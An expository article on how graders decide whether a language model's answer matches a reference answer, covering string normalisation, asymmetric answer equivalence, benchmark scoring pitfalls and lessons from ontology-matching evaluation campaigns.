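# Judging whether a model's answer means the same as the reference answer

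## What it means for an answer to match a reference

Answer matching is the step of an AI evaluation where a *grader* decides whether a model's output means the same as a *reference answer*, a correct answer stored in advance. Many benchmarks (standard tests) for language models depend on it. The benchmark's makers write the questions and reference answers. The grader may be a person, a few lines of code or another language model. The score reported for the model being tested is the total of the grader's verdicts over all the questions.

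Matching an answer to a reference is hard because one meaning has many *surface forms*, or exact sequences of characters. Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and the reference answer is "1/2". Three models correctly respond "1/2", "0.5" and "one half", and a fourth responds "1/20". The simplest grader, *exact match*, accepts only responses identical to the reference, so it accepts "1/2" and rejects the other three. A looser rule, containment, accepts any response that contains the reference. It still rejects "0.5" and "one half", and it wrongly accepts "1/20", which begins with "1/2". Counting the edits between response and reference also fails, because one extra character turns "1/2" into "1/20", whereas "0.5" differs from "1/2" in every position and "one half" shares no characters with it. The response "1/20" is a *near miss*, a wrong answer that looks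 almost like the reference, and both containment and edit counting rank it above two correct answers.

### The formal problem

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, define grading as a set membership problem. A model receives a question $Q$ and generates a response $R$. Let $\mathcal{A}_Q$ be the set of all finite outputs that correctly answer $Q$. Grading means deciding whether $R \in \mathcal{A}_Q$.

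String comparison is enough when $\mathcal{A}_Q$ has only one member, which is rare. A mathematical answer has infinitely many equivalent expressions, though we can often recognise them using the rules of algebra. An answer in ordinary language has too many paraphrases to list efficiently.

The evaluator therefore never has all of $\mathcal{A}_Q$, only one reference answer $a$ from it, or a few. In practice the grader instead decides whether $R \equiv a$ given $Q$, meaning that the response and the reference are equivalent as answers to this question. Equivalence depends on the question. For example, "The capital of France" can replace "Paris" when the question asks where somebody was born, but not when it asks what the capital of France is called.

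Testing for equivalence to the reference instead of membership in $\mathcal{A}_Q$ can reject correct answers. If the reference is correct, anything equivalent to it is correct too, but when $\mathcal{A}_Q$ contains answers with different meanings, some correct answers are not equivalent to the reference. For example, if the request is "name a prime number between 10 and 20" and the reference is "13", even a flawless test of equivalence will reject "17". Chandak and colleagues, whose experiments generally favour comparison with a reference over judging without one, give an exception of this kind. If the task is to produce a graph that contains a cycle, looking for a cycle in the response can be much easier than working out whether the response has the same structure as a stored graph.

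### Four steps from output to score

A grader usually works in four steps. It extracts the answer from the surrounding text, normalises it and the reference (rewrites both by fixed rules, such as lowercasing), compares the results, and combines the verdicts into a score. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on a training method, describes such a grader for competition mathematics. The model is instructed to put its final answer in a box, and the grader extracts the contents of the last box. It then puts fractions and roots into a standard form and strips units and currency signs. If both sides are numbers, it accepts a difference of up to $10^{-6}$; failing that, it subtracts one expression from the other symbolically and accepts a result of zero. The score is the share of problems with an accepted answer.

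Errors can enter at each step, and extraction causes many of them. When a response has no boxed answer, *Entropy Regularization* deliberately does not fall back on the last number in the text. If the reference is 4 and the model breaks off after writing "so x + 1 = 4", a grader using that fallback would extract the 4 and count the problem as solved.

Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, found a cruder fallback in the released code of MMAD, a benchmark of industrial inspection from photographs. When the code can't read an option from a response, it picks the option with the most similar spelling, however slight the similarity. Asked whether a part was defective, with the options "Yes" and "No", one model replied "The object is a nail." The code picked "Yes", which happened to be correct. On the same stored outputs, Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% with this fallback and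 52.2% when the scorer marked every unreadable response wrong. The choice of fallback made no difference for models that always replied with a clean option letter.

The lower number can be wrong too. Hasan and Lwowski checked 110 MMAD responses that lacked a clean letter against human readings. The model had committed to an option in only 23% of them, yet the spelling rule scored 72% as correct. But the strict rule discarded the 17% in which the model had stated the right answer in words, such as "No."

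Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* and found similar problems. One benchmark limited responses to five tokens (word fragments), but the service behind GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The extractor then took option letters from the error messages and treated them as the model's answers, which produced a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

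At the comparison step, Berriche and colleagues report that the same outputs from one model scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match, which compares only the start of a response. The most extreme case came from aggregation, where one task left unreadable responses out of the denominator. Gemma-4 gave two readable responses out of 1,000, both correct, and so scored 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the model's ability, since it scored 70.9% after Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, generation settings and extraction.

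### False rejection, false acceptance and the measures built on them

A grader can mark a correct answer wrong (a *false rejection*) or a wrong answer correct (a *false acceptance*). Counting these errors requires verdicts more trustworthy than the grader's own, usually human labels.

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), human annotators judged answers that two language models gave to open-ended factual questions. They marked 115 of the answers correct and 26 wrong. The table compares their verdicts with those of two string rules.

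| | Exact match | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 67 | 96 |
| Correct answers rejected (false rejections) | 48 | 19 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptances) | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 26 | 24 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Recall | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are really correct. Containment accepted 96 + 2 = 98 answers, so its precision is 96/98, or 0.98. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that the grader accepted: 96/115, or 0.83. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two,

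$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which stays low if either of them is low. A grader that accepted everything would have perfect recall, and one that accepted a single safe answer would have perfect precision, so neither number means much alone.

F1 hides the direction of the errors, which determines whether a model's score is too high or too low. By the human labels, 82% of these answers are correct. Exact match would put accuracy at 48% and containment at 70%, so both understate how well the models did.

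Precision also depends on how many of the answers being graded are wrong. Containment accepted 2 of 26 wrong answers, about 8%. If it kept the same error rates on a much harder benchmark, where only 100 of 1,000 answers were correct, it would accept about 83 correct answers and 69 wrong ones. Its precision would fall from 0.98 to roughly 0.55, though the exact figure is unreliable because the 8% rate rests on only two errors. A grader with high precision on a strong model's answers can therefore have low precision on a weak model's answers or on a difficult test.

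### Normalisation as a function

Normalisation is a function $f$ from strings to strings. Exact match after normalisation accepts a response $x$ for a reference $y$ when $f(x) = f(y)$. This groups strings by normal form and treats all strings in a group as the same answer. Ideally, each group would contain every string that expresses one particular meaning, and no others.

If $f$ is too weak, it splits one meaning between several groups and causes false rejections. For example, lowercasing and deleting spaces leaves "1/2", "0.5" and "one half" in separate groups. If $f$ is too strong, it merges different meanings and causes false acceptances. The pipeline in *How Does A Text Preprocessing Pipeline Affect Ontology Matching?* (Qiang, Taylor and Wang, 2024) splits names into words, lowercases them, deletes common filler words and reduces each remaining word to its stem. It correctly turns both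 "reviews" and "isReviewing" into "review". But standard lists of filler words include single letters left over from contractions, such as the "y" of "y'know", and deleting that letter from "Chromosome_Y" leaves only the name of chromosomes in general.

Such pipelines cannot be tuned just by adding more steps. If $f(x) = f(y)$, then $g(f(x)) = g(f(y))$ for any further step $g$, so an added step can merge groups of answers but never separate them. It may fix false rejections and may cause false acceptances, but it can't fix false acceptances or cause false rejections.

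Some comparison rules cannot be expressed as equality of normal forms under any $f$. Equality of normal forms is transitive, meaning that if $x$ matches $y$ and $y$ matches $z$, then $x$ matches $z$. Numerical tolerance is not. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, 0.5 matches 0.5000008 and 0.5000008 matches 0.5000016, but 0.5 does not match 0.5000016. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) uses a much looser rule to compare a model's candidate answers with one another. It treats $x$, $x/100$ and $100x$ as matches for $x$, so that 50% is recognised whether a model writes it as 0.5 or as 50. But the rule also equates 50 with 5,000, so if the question asks for a price, an answer wrong by a factor of a hundred passes. The lack of transitivity does little harm with a single reference, but a program that sorts many answers into groups may get different groups depending on which answer it starts with.

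The strings alone don't determine how strong $f$ should be. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) defines correctness relative to an equivalence relation specific to each dataset. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, instructs its grader to accept 0.5 for both 1/2 and 50%. But it would be reasonable to reject 0.5 in a test of whether pupils can write probabilities as fractions. Whether an answer matches depends on the evaluation's *match rule*, a written statement of which differences from the reference are allowed.

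### Ontology matching

Researchers who maintain technical vocabularies have worked on a closely related problem for over two decades. An *ontology* is a formal, machine-readable description of a field that lists its concepts, the relations between them and often individual instances. Separate groups build ontologies of the same field and choose different names for the same concepts. *Ontology matching* is the task of finding which concepts in two such ontologies mean the same thing.

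The basic unit of ontology matching is a *correspondence*, which Qiang and colleagues define as a 4-tuple $(e_1, e_2, r, c)$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are entities from the two ontologies, $r$ is the relation between them, such as "equivalent" or "narrower than", and $c$ is a confidence between 0 and 1. For example, a matching system might output (lateral rectus nerve, abducent nerve, equivalent, 0.9). A set of correspondences is an alignment, and the set that experts have accepted as correct is the *reference alignment*. *KROMA* (2025), a matching system built on language models, describes the outcome as a partition of all concepts from both ontologies into classes of mutually equivalent concepts, like the groups of a normalising function.

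The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative has compared ontology-matching systems in public campaigns since 2004. Organisers release pairs of ontologies, developers submit their systems, and the organisers score the output against reference alignments by precision, recall and F1. The 2025 campaign had 12 tracks and 20 systems (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*).

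The Anatomy track shows why the field avoids plain accuracy. It pairs 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy with 3,304 classes of human anatomy, which makes about nine million possible pairs. Judging by the published scores, only around 1,500 of these are true correspondences. A program that returned nothing would be right about more than 99.9% of the pairs.

The track's simplest baseline links two classes when their names are the same string. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.622 for it, close to the 1.00 and 0.58 of exact match on the factual questions, though the material is unrelated. In both cases, identical strings were almost always true matches, but looking only for identical strings missed around two fifths of the true matches. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) likewise says that many correspondences are *trivial matches*, which a string comparison finds,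 while a good share need careful analysis and sometimes medical knowledge.

Newer matching methods also resemble grading. *GenOM* (2025) gives a language model the names, synonyms, parent concepts and definitions of two biomedical concepts and has it reply YES or NO on whether they refer to the same real-world entity. Replacing the two concepts with a response and a reference answer would more or less turn this into a grading prompt. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2026) uses the language model only for highly uncertain correspondences, and a grader could do the same with uncertain answers.

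The largest difference between ontology matching and grading is that ontology matching links two closed lists. Every concept is known in advance, so a developer can run a normalisation over both lists and inspect everything it merges. A grader reads open text, so its rules must handle strings that nobody has seen. Matching systems also have more information to use. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), a study of formalised law, lists the signals that a curated ontology supplies: labels, a hierarchy, instances and logical axioms. A short answer such as "0.5" has none of these, so the grader has only the question as context.

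The two fields also differ in that an OAEI campaign tests the matching system, while a model evaluation uses the grader to test the model. Applying OAEI's methods to grading means testing the grader itself, with pairs of response and reference as the candidate correspondences and human verdicts as the reference alignment. The counts from Feng and colleagues are a small test of this kind.

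## Deciding what counts as a match and preparing the references

Human verdicts are only a useful standard for a grader if the people giving them apply the same match rule. Suppose the reference is "15 April 1912" and a model answers "1912". One annotator accepts the answer because the year is right, and another rejects it because the day and month are missing. They disagree because they have different ideas of what the question was testing. If the evaluator writes the rule down before grading, annotators can decide such cases the same way, and nobody can choose a rule later to favour a model whose score they have already seen.

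The reference answer may be wrong, it may be one of several correct answers, or experts may disagree about it. A precise match rule doesn't solve these problems, because it only sets how far a response may differ from the reference.

### What a match rule has to settle

Chandak and colleagues wrote a short rule for the two annotators who graded free-form answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two multiple-choice benchmarks of difficult academic questions. A numerical answer could differ from the reference by at most 1%. If a response was more or less specific than the reference, the annotators accepted it only if it included everything in the reference. For example, "15 April 1912" would pass if the reference was "1912", but not the reverse. If the question left the expected format or level of detail unclear, the annotators marked the question as doubtful.

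Even a rule as simple as the 1% limit needs testing on examples. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) discusses a question about how far sea levels will rise between 1990 and 2100. The reference is "50–140 cm", and the response "0.5–1.4 m" gives the same range in metres. A model might instead answer "1.6–4.6 feet", which is also correct to one decimal place. But 1.6 feet is 48.8 cm, about 2.5% below the reference's lower bound, so the 1% limit rejects it. A better rule for this question would convert the reference into the response's unit and compare the two at two significant figures. The rule should also cover a response with no unit, which is harmless if the question asks for centimetres and ambiguous otherwise.

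Some aliases, or alternative names for the same thing, are valid for one question only. Bulian and colleagues give the example of a question about whom the inventor Nikola Tesla expected to run the world of the future. The reference is "women", but "Queen Bees" is also acceptable because the source passage uses the phrase as a metaphor for women. No general list of aliases should contain that pair. Such cases seem to be rare: in a random sample of 100 examples, only 2–3% needed a close reading of the passage. Other answers match only at a certain time. In June 2022, "February 2022" and "4 months ago" were both correct answers to a question about the last Olympics, but they are equivalent only in that month, so a rule that allows relative dates has to specify the date of the answer.

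Extra detail is probably the hardest thing to write a rule for. A language model may add a middle name or an exact date that appears in neither the reference nor the source, and it may have made the detail up. Graders can ignore such additions, check them, or reject any that they can't confirm. Ignoring them takes the least work, but then a response that is right about the reference fact and wrong about everything else gets full marks. Accepting any response that includes the reference also lets models gain by hedging, since "Paris or Lyon" includes "Paris". Chandak and colleagues note that they did not test this kind of gaming. One way to prevent it is to require that every alternative in a response be acceptable by itself.

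The rule's wording matters as well as its content. Bulian and colleagues first asked raters only whether one answer could replace the other, and put the exact definition in the general task description. Raters were often confused about the details, and the task went better once the question itself stated the conditions. The instructions also avoided the word "equivalence" because raters might have interpreted it in different ways.

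### Answer equivalence has a direction

The definition behind those instructions is the most careful one available for short answers. Take a question $q$, a source passage $c$ and two answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ from that passage. Bulian and colleagues count $a_2$ as a good answer in place of $a_1$ if both of these conditions hold, given $q$ and $c$:

1. $a_2$ contains all the relevant information in $a_1$, and possibly more.
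2. $a_2$ adds nothing misleading to $a_1$, and no excessive irrelevant information.

In grading, $a_1$ is the reference and $a_2$ is the response. The table applies the definition to examples from the same work, with the questions shortened.

| Question | Reference | Response | Good in place of the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teachers are retiring most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | Yes: the question already supplies "teachers" |
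| Which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency? | HIV/AIDS | HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication | Yes: it adds relevant information |
| What else is typical of Southern California's weather? | infrequent rain | rain | No: it drops the important word |
| What do people believe about NP and co-NP? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | No: it is a different claim |

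Bulian and colleagues call this relation "answer equivalence", but it isn't an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense because it isn't symmetric. In the immunodeficiency example, the longer answer can replace "HIV/AIDS" because it loses nothing. If the longer answer were the reference, the response "HIV/AIDS" would omit a relevant cause and fail the first condition. But if the reference contains irrelevant or misleading words, a response without them is an improvement and gets full credit.

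No normalising function can therefore express this relation exactly, because equality of normal forms always works in both directions. The direction also matters in practice. Bulian and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the human ratings, and it was right on 89.7% of the test examples, compared with 84.6% for a symmetrised version of the same model.

The ratings used questions from SQuAD, a benchmark about Wikipedia passages in which each reference answer is a phrase from the passage. Bulian and colleagues collected answers from several question-answering systems, removed those identical to a reference, and showed raters the question, the passage, the reference and the system's answer. Raters first decided whether the system's answer was completely different from the reference. If it wasn't, they decided whether it would give the person asking at least the same information,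 without important omissions or misleading or superfluous additions. If it wouldn't, they answered two more questions, about what the answer had left out and what it had added.

Raters judged 55% of the pairs that exact match counted as errors to be equivalent. For Luke, the strongest of three systems that Bulian and colleagues compared in full, accuracy was 89.8% by exact match and 96.8% by human judgement, so the true error rate was about a third of the apparent one. Exact match also exaggerated Luke's lead over BiDAF, the weakest system, which was 18.1 percentage points by exact match and 13.5 by human judgement.

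Raters agreed fully on over 88% of the roughly 2,500 examples with more than one rating, and two randomly chosen ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. So people can apply an asymmetric definition fairly consistently if it is spelled out. But the repeat ratings covered only one system's answers, which were all short phrases copied from a passage the raters could see. Raters could therefore always check an added detail against the passage. When a language model writes from memory, checking an added detail may require research, so I expect agreement to be lower.

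### Relations other than sameness

A response can fail to match the reference in different ways. If the question is where somebody was born and the reference is "Paris", then "France" is broader, "Montmartre" is narrower, and "Lyon" is incompatible with it. A grader that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" can't distinguish all three.

The Beyond Equivalence track, new in OAEI's 2025 ontology-matching campaign, tests these distinctions. Systems must choose one of five mutually exclusive relations between two concepts: equivalent, broader, narrower, overlapping or disjoint (sharing no members). Part of the data comes from industrial product classifications, which divide the same goods in different ways, so exact counterparts are scarce. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report 255 equivalences, 1,627 broader or narrower pairs and 17,738 overlaps in the reference alignment between two of these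 classifications, GPC and UNSPSC. Only 1.3% of these correspondences are equivalences. The best system's F1 on this pair was 0.56% out of a possible 100%.

The organisers scored the same outputs in two ways. The traditional score gives credit only for the exact relation, while isAmong gives partial credit. As OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation* explains, isAmong replaces each correspondence with the set of more specific classes that it covers in the other ontology, then measures how much the predicted set overlaps with the reference set. Suppose the reference links "citrus fruit" to a group that covers oranges, lemons, limes and grapefruit, and a system links it to a group that covers only oranges and lemons. The system gets no credit under the traditional score. Under isAmong, both of its predicted classes are correct, but they are only two of the reference's four classes, so precision is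 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

The choice of score changed which system came out on top. Averaged over all ten datasets, LogMap-Bio had the best traditional F1 (19.3%, against 14.0% for LogMap), while LogMap had the best isAmong F1 (19.6%, against 17.9% for LogMap-Bio). On a dataset called g1-web, the order of the four systems with results turned upside down:

| System | Traditional F1 | isAmong F1 |
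|---|---|---|
| MDMapper | 51.5% | 40.7% |
| LogMap-Bio | 48.9% | 41.5% |
| LogMap-KG | 25.2% | 48.8% |
| LogMap | 6.1% | 48.8% |

Partial credit is not necessarily fairer. LogMap and LogMap-KG had the same traditional recall on g1-web, 53.6%, but precision was 3.2% for LogMap and 16.5% for LogMap-KG. LogMap must therefore have returned about five times as many correspondences to find the same number of correct ones. Their isAmong scores are identical, so the partial-credit measure did not penalise the surplus on this dataset.

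The Pharmacogenomics track makes the choice of relation even more explicit. Its systems match statements about how genes affect people's responses to drugs, such as that codeine does not work as expected in patients with a certain version of the gene CYP2D6. Each statement combines drugs, genetic factors and phenotypes (here, the observed outcomes). One statement can be identical to another, equivalent to it, more specific, more general or only related. A statement may be more specific because it is about a version of a gene rather than the gene in general, or about a haemorrhage rather than a vascular disorder.

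Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues define two settings for scoring this track. In the fine-grained setting, a correspondence is correct only if its relation is the one in the reference. In the coarse-grained setting, any relation is correct as long as the reference links the two statements. If a system outputs "identical" where the reference has "equivalent", the answer is wrong in the fine-grained setting but right in the coarse-grained one. There are no results to compare the settings yet, because no system in the 2025 campaign produced usable output on the track's tasks. LogMap appeared to rely entirely on names, which the statements don't have. Another system, Matcha, could match a sample of two statements but ran out of memory on the real tasks.

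For a model evaluation, the coarse-grained setting would often be too generous, since it would accept "vascular disorder" for "haemorrhage" in a test of diagnosis. The fine-grained setting would be too strict whenever the extra precision doesn't matter to the user. As a sensible compromise, the grader can record how the response relates to the reference, and a separate match rule can define which relations get credit. If the evaluator later changes the rule, they can recompute the score from the stored relations without anyone rereading the responses.

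### References that contain errors or disputed answers

All of this takes the reference as given. OAEI's Conference track has had to revise its references several times and has published scores under more than one version, so we can see how much the reference affects the result. The track uses seven ontologies about organising conferences, and each pair is a matching task, for a total of 21.

Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues describe the oldest reference alignment, ra1, as manually curated but not fully complete. The organisers extended it to make ra2, then corrected ra2 to make rar2, which became the main reference. They used logic to find suspicious correspondences. If we merge two ontologies by treating matched concepts as the same, the result should satisfy two principles. *Consistency* requires that every concept still be able to have members. *Conservativity* requires that the merger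 create no new relations between concepts from the same ontology. OAEI reports that ra2 has no consistency violations and that rar2 has no violations of either kind.

In the systems' own 2025 outputs, one of the most common conservativity violations was a new relation between "Record_of_attendance" and "City", two concepts from the same ontology. A correspondence that produces such a relation is very likely wrong. But OAEI warns that some violations are false alarms, because a new relation can be true even if the original ontology did not imply it. The check is therefore more useful for selecting correspondences for a person to review than for deciding which ones to keep.

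Short reference answers rarely have enough logical structure for this, but a weaker version is possible. If two questions in a benchmark have reference answers that can't both be true, at least one of the references is wrong.

The track also has a crowd-sourced reference, which gives each correspondence in ra1 a confidence equal to the share of people in a group who agreed with it. The group could only vote on correspondences already in ra1, so some confidences fell from 1.0 to nearly 0, but nobody added any correspondences.

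OAEI scores systems against this reference in two ways. The discrete method treats correspondences with a confidence of at least 0.5 as correct and the rest as incorrect. The continuous method uses the confidences themselves, so that missing a match that almost everybody accepts costs more than missing a controversial one. In OAEI's example, 85% of people accept a correspondence and a system gives it a confidence of 0.40. The system earns $0.85 \times 0.40 = 0.34$ of a true positive and incurs $0.85 - 0.40 = 0.45$ of a false negative. (The two don't add up to 0.85, so this is a scoring convention and not a division of one match into parts.)

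The table gives the F1 of the seven systems in 2025. A "sharp" reference is one in which every correspondence has confidence 1.

| System | Sharp, rar2 | Sharp, ra1 | Crowd, discrete | Crowd, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| LogMap | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Matcha | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Agent-OM | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| MDMapper | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
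| LogMapLt | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| LSMatch | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Extending and correcting the reference had little effect on how the systems compared. Every system scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower on rar2 than on ra1, and OAEI reports that the systems ranked in the same order under ra1, ra2 and rar2. Allowing for disagreement had a much larger effect. F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 on the sharp version of ra1, but only from 0.65 to 0.69 under continuous scoring. LSMatch, the weakest system on the sharp reference, moved slightly ahead of LogMap.

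The published scores also show how many correspondences were in dispute. LSMatch gives all its correspondences the same confidence, so its output is the same under the sharp and discrete methods. Its precision was 0.88 under both, so the number of correct correspondences was about the same, yet its recall rose from 0.42 under the sharp method to 0.53 under the discrete one. That can only happen if the discrete reference is smaller, in this case by about a fifth. The scores of the other four systems with fixed confidences imply the same proportion. Roughly one in five of the correspondences that experts had put in the reference therefore had the support of less than half of the group.

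The narrow range under continuous scoring is weak evidence that the systems are equally good. The disputed correspondences may have been bad, in which case the sharp reference penalised cautious systems for leaving them out. Or they may have been correct but hard, in which case the crowd removed exactly the cases that separate a good system from one that only matches similar names. The results don't show which explanation is right, and it could differ between correspondences. The crowd also couldn't fix the known weakness of ra1, its missing correspondences, because it had no way to add any.

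### References that cover only some of the answers

Sometimes a reference is incomplete by design. OAEI's Knowledge Graph track matches entries from fan-written wikis about films, games, comics and books. Some of these wikis have over 100,000 entries, too many to match by hand, so the organisers took most of the reference from links that the wikis' authors had placed between pages. They used only links in sections whose heading contains "link". They dropped pages that linked to several concepts in the other wiki, dropped links that shared a target, and checked links to disambiguation pages by hand. The resulting correspondences are one-to-one and cover only some of the entries.

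Recall is easy to estimate with a partial reference, as the share of the known correspondences that a system finds. Precision is harder, because a correspondence that isn't in the reference may be wrong, or the reference may just not cover it. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues resolve this by assuming that each wiki represents each concept only once. Suppose the reference links entry $a_1$ in one wiki to entry $b_1$ in another. If a system links $a_1$ to $b_2$, the link is a false positive, because $a_1$ already has its only counterpart. If a system links $a_9$ to $b_9$ and the reference contains neither entry, the link doesn't count at all.

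The assumption fails when a wiki has two entries for the same thing, and a correct correspondence can then count as wrong. It also leaves much of the output unexamined. Matcha returned about 29,000 correspondences between individual entries per task, roughly five times as many as DogMa, the system with the best overall F1. Matcha's precision on the tasks it completed was 0.67, but this counts only correspondences that involve an entry in the reference, and precision on the rest could be much higher or lower.

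A benchmark with one stored answer per question relies on nearly the same assumption, which fails for requests like "name a prime number between 10 and 20".

### Preparing references for a model benchmark

The prime number question can easily be fixed by storing all four answers. Listing several accepted answers works well when the correct answers are few and can be found. It also helps when the same answer can be worded in different ways. SQuAD's development set has up to six references per question, three on average. Bulian and colleagues scored Luke by *token F1*, which measures the overlap in words between a response and the closest reference. Luke scored 87.3% with one reference and 95.0% with all of them. With their trained model as the grader, the extra references made a smaller difference, from 93.0% to 97.0%, as one would expect from a grader that already recognises paraphrases.

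Listing acceptable answers mainly requires human work, and each further answer tends to save fewer correct responses from being marked wrong than the one before. Each added reference is also another string that a loose grader can match by mistake. For many questions, the list can never be complete. Chandak and colleagues note that when questions have several correct answers with different meanings, matching against references is only reliable if the benchmark stores as many of those answers as possible.

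Instead, they filtered the questions, keeping only those that were specific enough to answer without the multiple-choice options and had a single correct answer, not counting paraphrases. For MMLU-Pro, they began with 12,000 questions and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rate how well each could be answered without its options. About 5,500 passed. They drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and two annotators rated each question from 1 to 5 on specificity and on uniqueness. Both annotators gave only 493 questions at least a 4 on both scales. For GPQA-Diamond, they skipped the automatic screening, annotated all 198 questions, and kept 126.

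Even after a language model had removed more than half of MMLU-Pro, people rejected another 38% of the sample. If they rejected the rest of the 5,500 at the same rate, fewer than 3,500 of the original 12,000 questions would remain. The work is also slow. Annotators spent about a minute per question on MMLU-Pro and five minutes on GPQA-Diamond, including the time to grade the responses.

The more serious problem is that filtering changes what the benchmark measures. Questions with numerical answers usually pass, but the filter removed a large share of the law, psychology and history questions. A model that is good at physics and poor at law will look better on the filtered set, even if the grader makes no mistakes.

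Chandak and colleagues suggest that filtering may matter less for ranking models than for measuring their accuracy, since unsuitable questions act as noise. Their own results only partly support this. When the test changed from multiple choice to free-form answers, Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably in the rankings on the unfiltered MMLU-Pro questions but not on the filtered ones. The noise may affect some models more than others, or the change in subjects may explain the difference.

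Benchmark makers can avoid discarding questions by writing suitable ones from the start. SimpleQA and BrowseComp, two benchmarks with short factual answers, asked their question writers for questions with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. This makes later filtering unnecessary, but it still narrows what the benchmark covers, since many important questions have no such answer.

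Keeping graded agreement, as the Conference track does, would let a benchmark retain some of those questions. Suppose ten lawyers answer a question, and seven give one answer while three give another. A benchmark could store both answers, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and score a model by the weight of the answer it matches. The benchmark's builders need to collect the answers before anyone votes on them. If the lawyers could only approve or reject a single stored answer, the minority's answer would score zero because they could not add it. The Conference crowd likewise could not add a missing correspondence.

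This requires several qualified people for every question, and the resulting score is harder to interpret. A model that always gave the majority's answer to questions like this one would score 0.7, which looks like a 30% error rate but is the highest possible score. The weights also measure agreement rather than truth, so a model loses credit when it is right and most experts are wrong. For short factual answers, the extra ratings may not be worth paying for. In Bulian and colleagues' data, over 88% of the examples with several ratings would have received a weight of exactly 0 or 1. An evaluator could collect two ratings for every question and pay for more only where the first two disagree.

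## Normalising text before comparing it

Even a long list of accepted answers won't cover every combination of capitals, hyphens and word endings that a model might use, so evaluators handle those differences by normalising the text. Most of the rules come from search engines, where somebody who types "automobile" also wants pages containing "Automobile". Ontology matchers apply the same rules to the names of concepts, and can measure whether each rule helps by scoring their results against reference alignments.

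### The four usual steps

The pipeline begins with *tokenisation*, which splits text into words. It turns "ArtGallery" and "art_gallery", two common styles of name in ontologies, into the same two words, apart from the capitals. But splitting discards separators, which sometimes affect the meaning. A tokeniser that breaks words at hyphens makes a "man-eating shark" identical to a "man eating shark". *Tokens and Terms*, a University of Waterloo textbook chapter on search engines, describes an even simpler rule, in which a token is any unbroken run of letters and digits. Under that rule, the programming languages C++ and C# both become "C".

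The next steps are lowercasing and removing punctuation. Lowercasing correctly matches "Automobile" at the start of a sentence with "automobile" in the middle of one, but it also matches "the Fed", the US central bank, with "fed", an example from Stanford NLP's *Capitalization/case-folding* (2008), part of an online textbook. Removing full stops matches "U.S.A." with "USA". But if the text is also lowercased, a search for "C.A.T." returns every page that mentions a cat, an example from Stanford NLP's *Normalization (equivalence classing of terms)*.

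*Stop-word removal* deletes very common words. It correctly matches "President of the United States" with "President of United States", but it also matches "flights to London" with "flights from London". Standard English lists contain "not", as well as the "y" of "Chromosome_Y", so the answer "NP is equal to co-NP" would match the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP". According to Stanford NLP's *Dropping common terms*, search engines once used lists of 200–300 stop words, later cut them to 7–12, and now generally use none.

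The last step reduces each word to a base form. *Stemming* removes endings by rule, while *lemmatisation* looks up the dictionary form. Either one makes "reviews" match "review". But Stanford NLP's *Stemming and lemmatization* notes that the widely used Porter stemmer turns "operating", "operative" and "operational" into "oper", so a search for "operative dentistry" can return pages about operating a dental practice. Lemmatisation makes fewer such mistakes, but it needs a full vocabulary and may need grammatical context, since "saw" can be a tool or the past tense of "see".

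Some bad merges happen only when two normalisation steps are combined. Qiang and colleagues give the example of "isReviewing" and "isReviewedBy", which describe opposite sides of a review. Stemming alone gives "is review" and "is review by", and stop-word removal alone gives "reviewing" and "reviewed", so either step by itself keeps the names distinct. Together, the two steps turn both names into "review", an error that an evaluator would miss by testing each step separately.

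### An experiment on 49 alignments

Qiang and colleagues tested each step against 49 reference alignments from eight OAEI tracks, covering subjects such as conference organisation, anatomy, food and materials science. They ran the name of every class and property through the pipeline, using its label instead if the name was only a code. If two names from different ontologies came out identical, they counted the pair as a match. They used no synonyms, hierarchy or other evidence, so any change in the scores came from the preprocessing. They added the steps one at a time and scored the matches after each.

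Tokenising the text and normalising case and punctuation usually raised precision, recall and F1. Stop-word removal and stemming or lemmatisation raised recall on some alignments but lowered precision and F1 on most. For the final step, lemmatisation had the same median recall as stemming and better precision. Among the stemmers, Porter and Snowball had identical scores. Lancaster, which is more aggressive, had lower precision than either and no better median recall.

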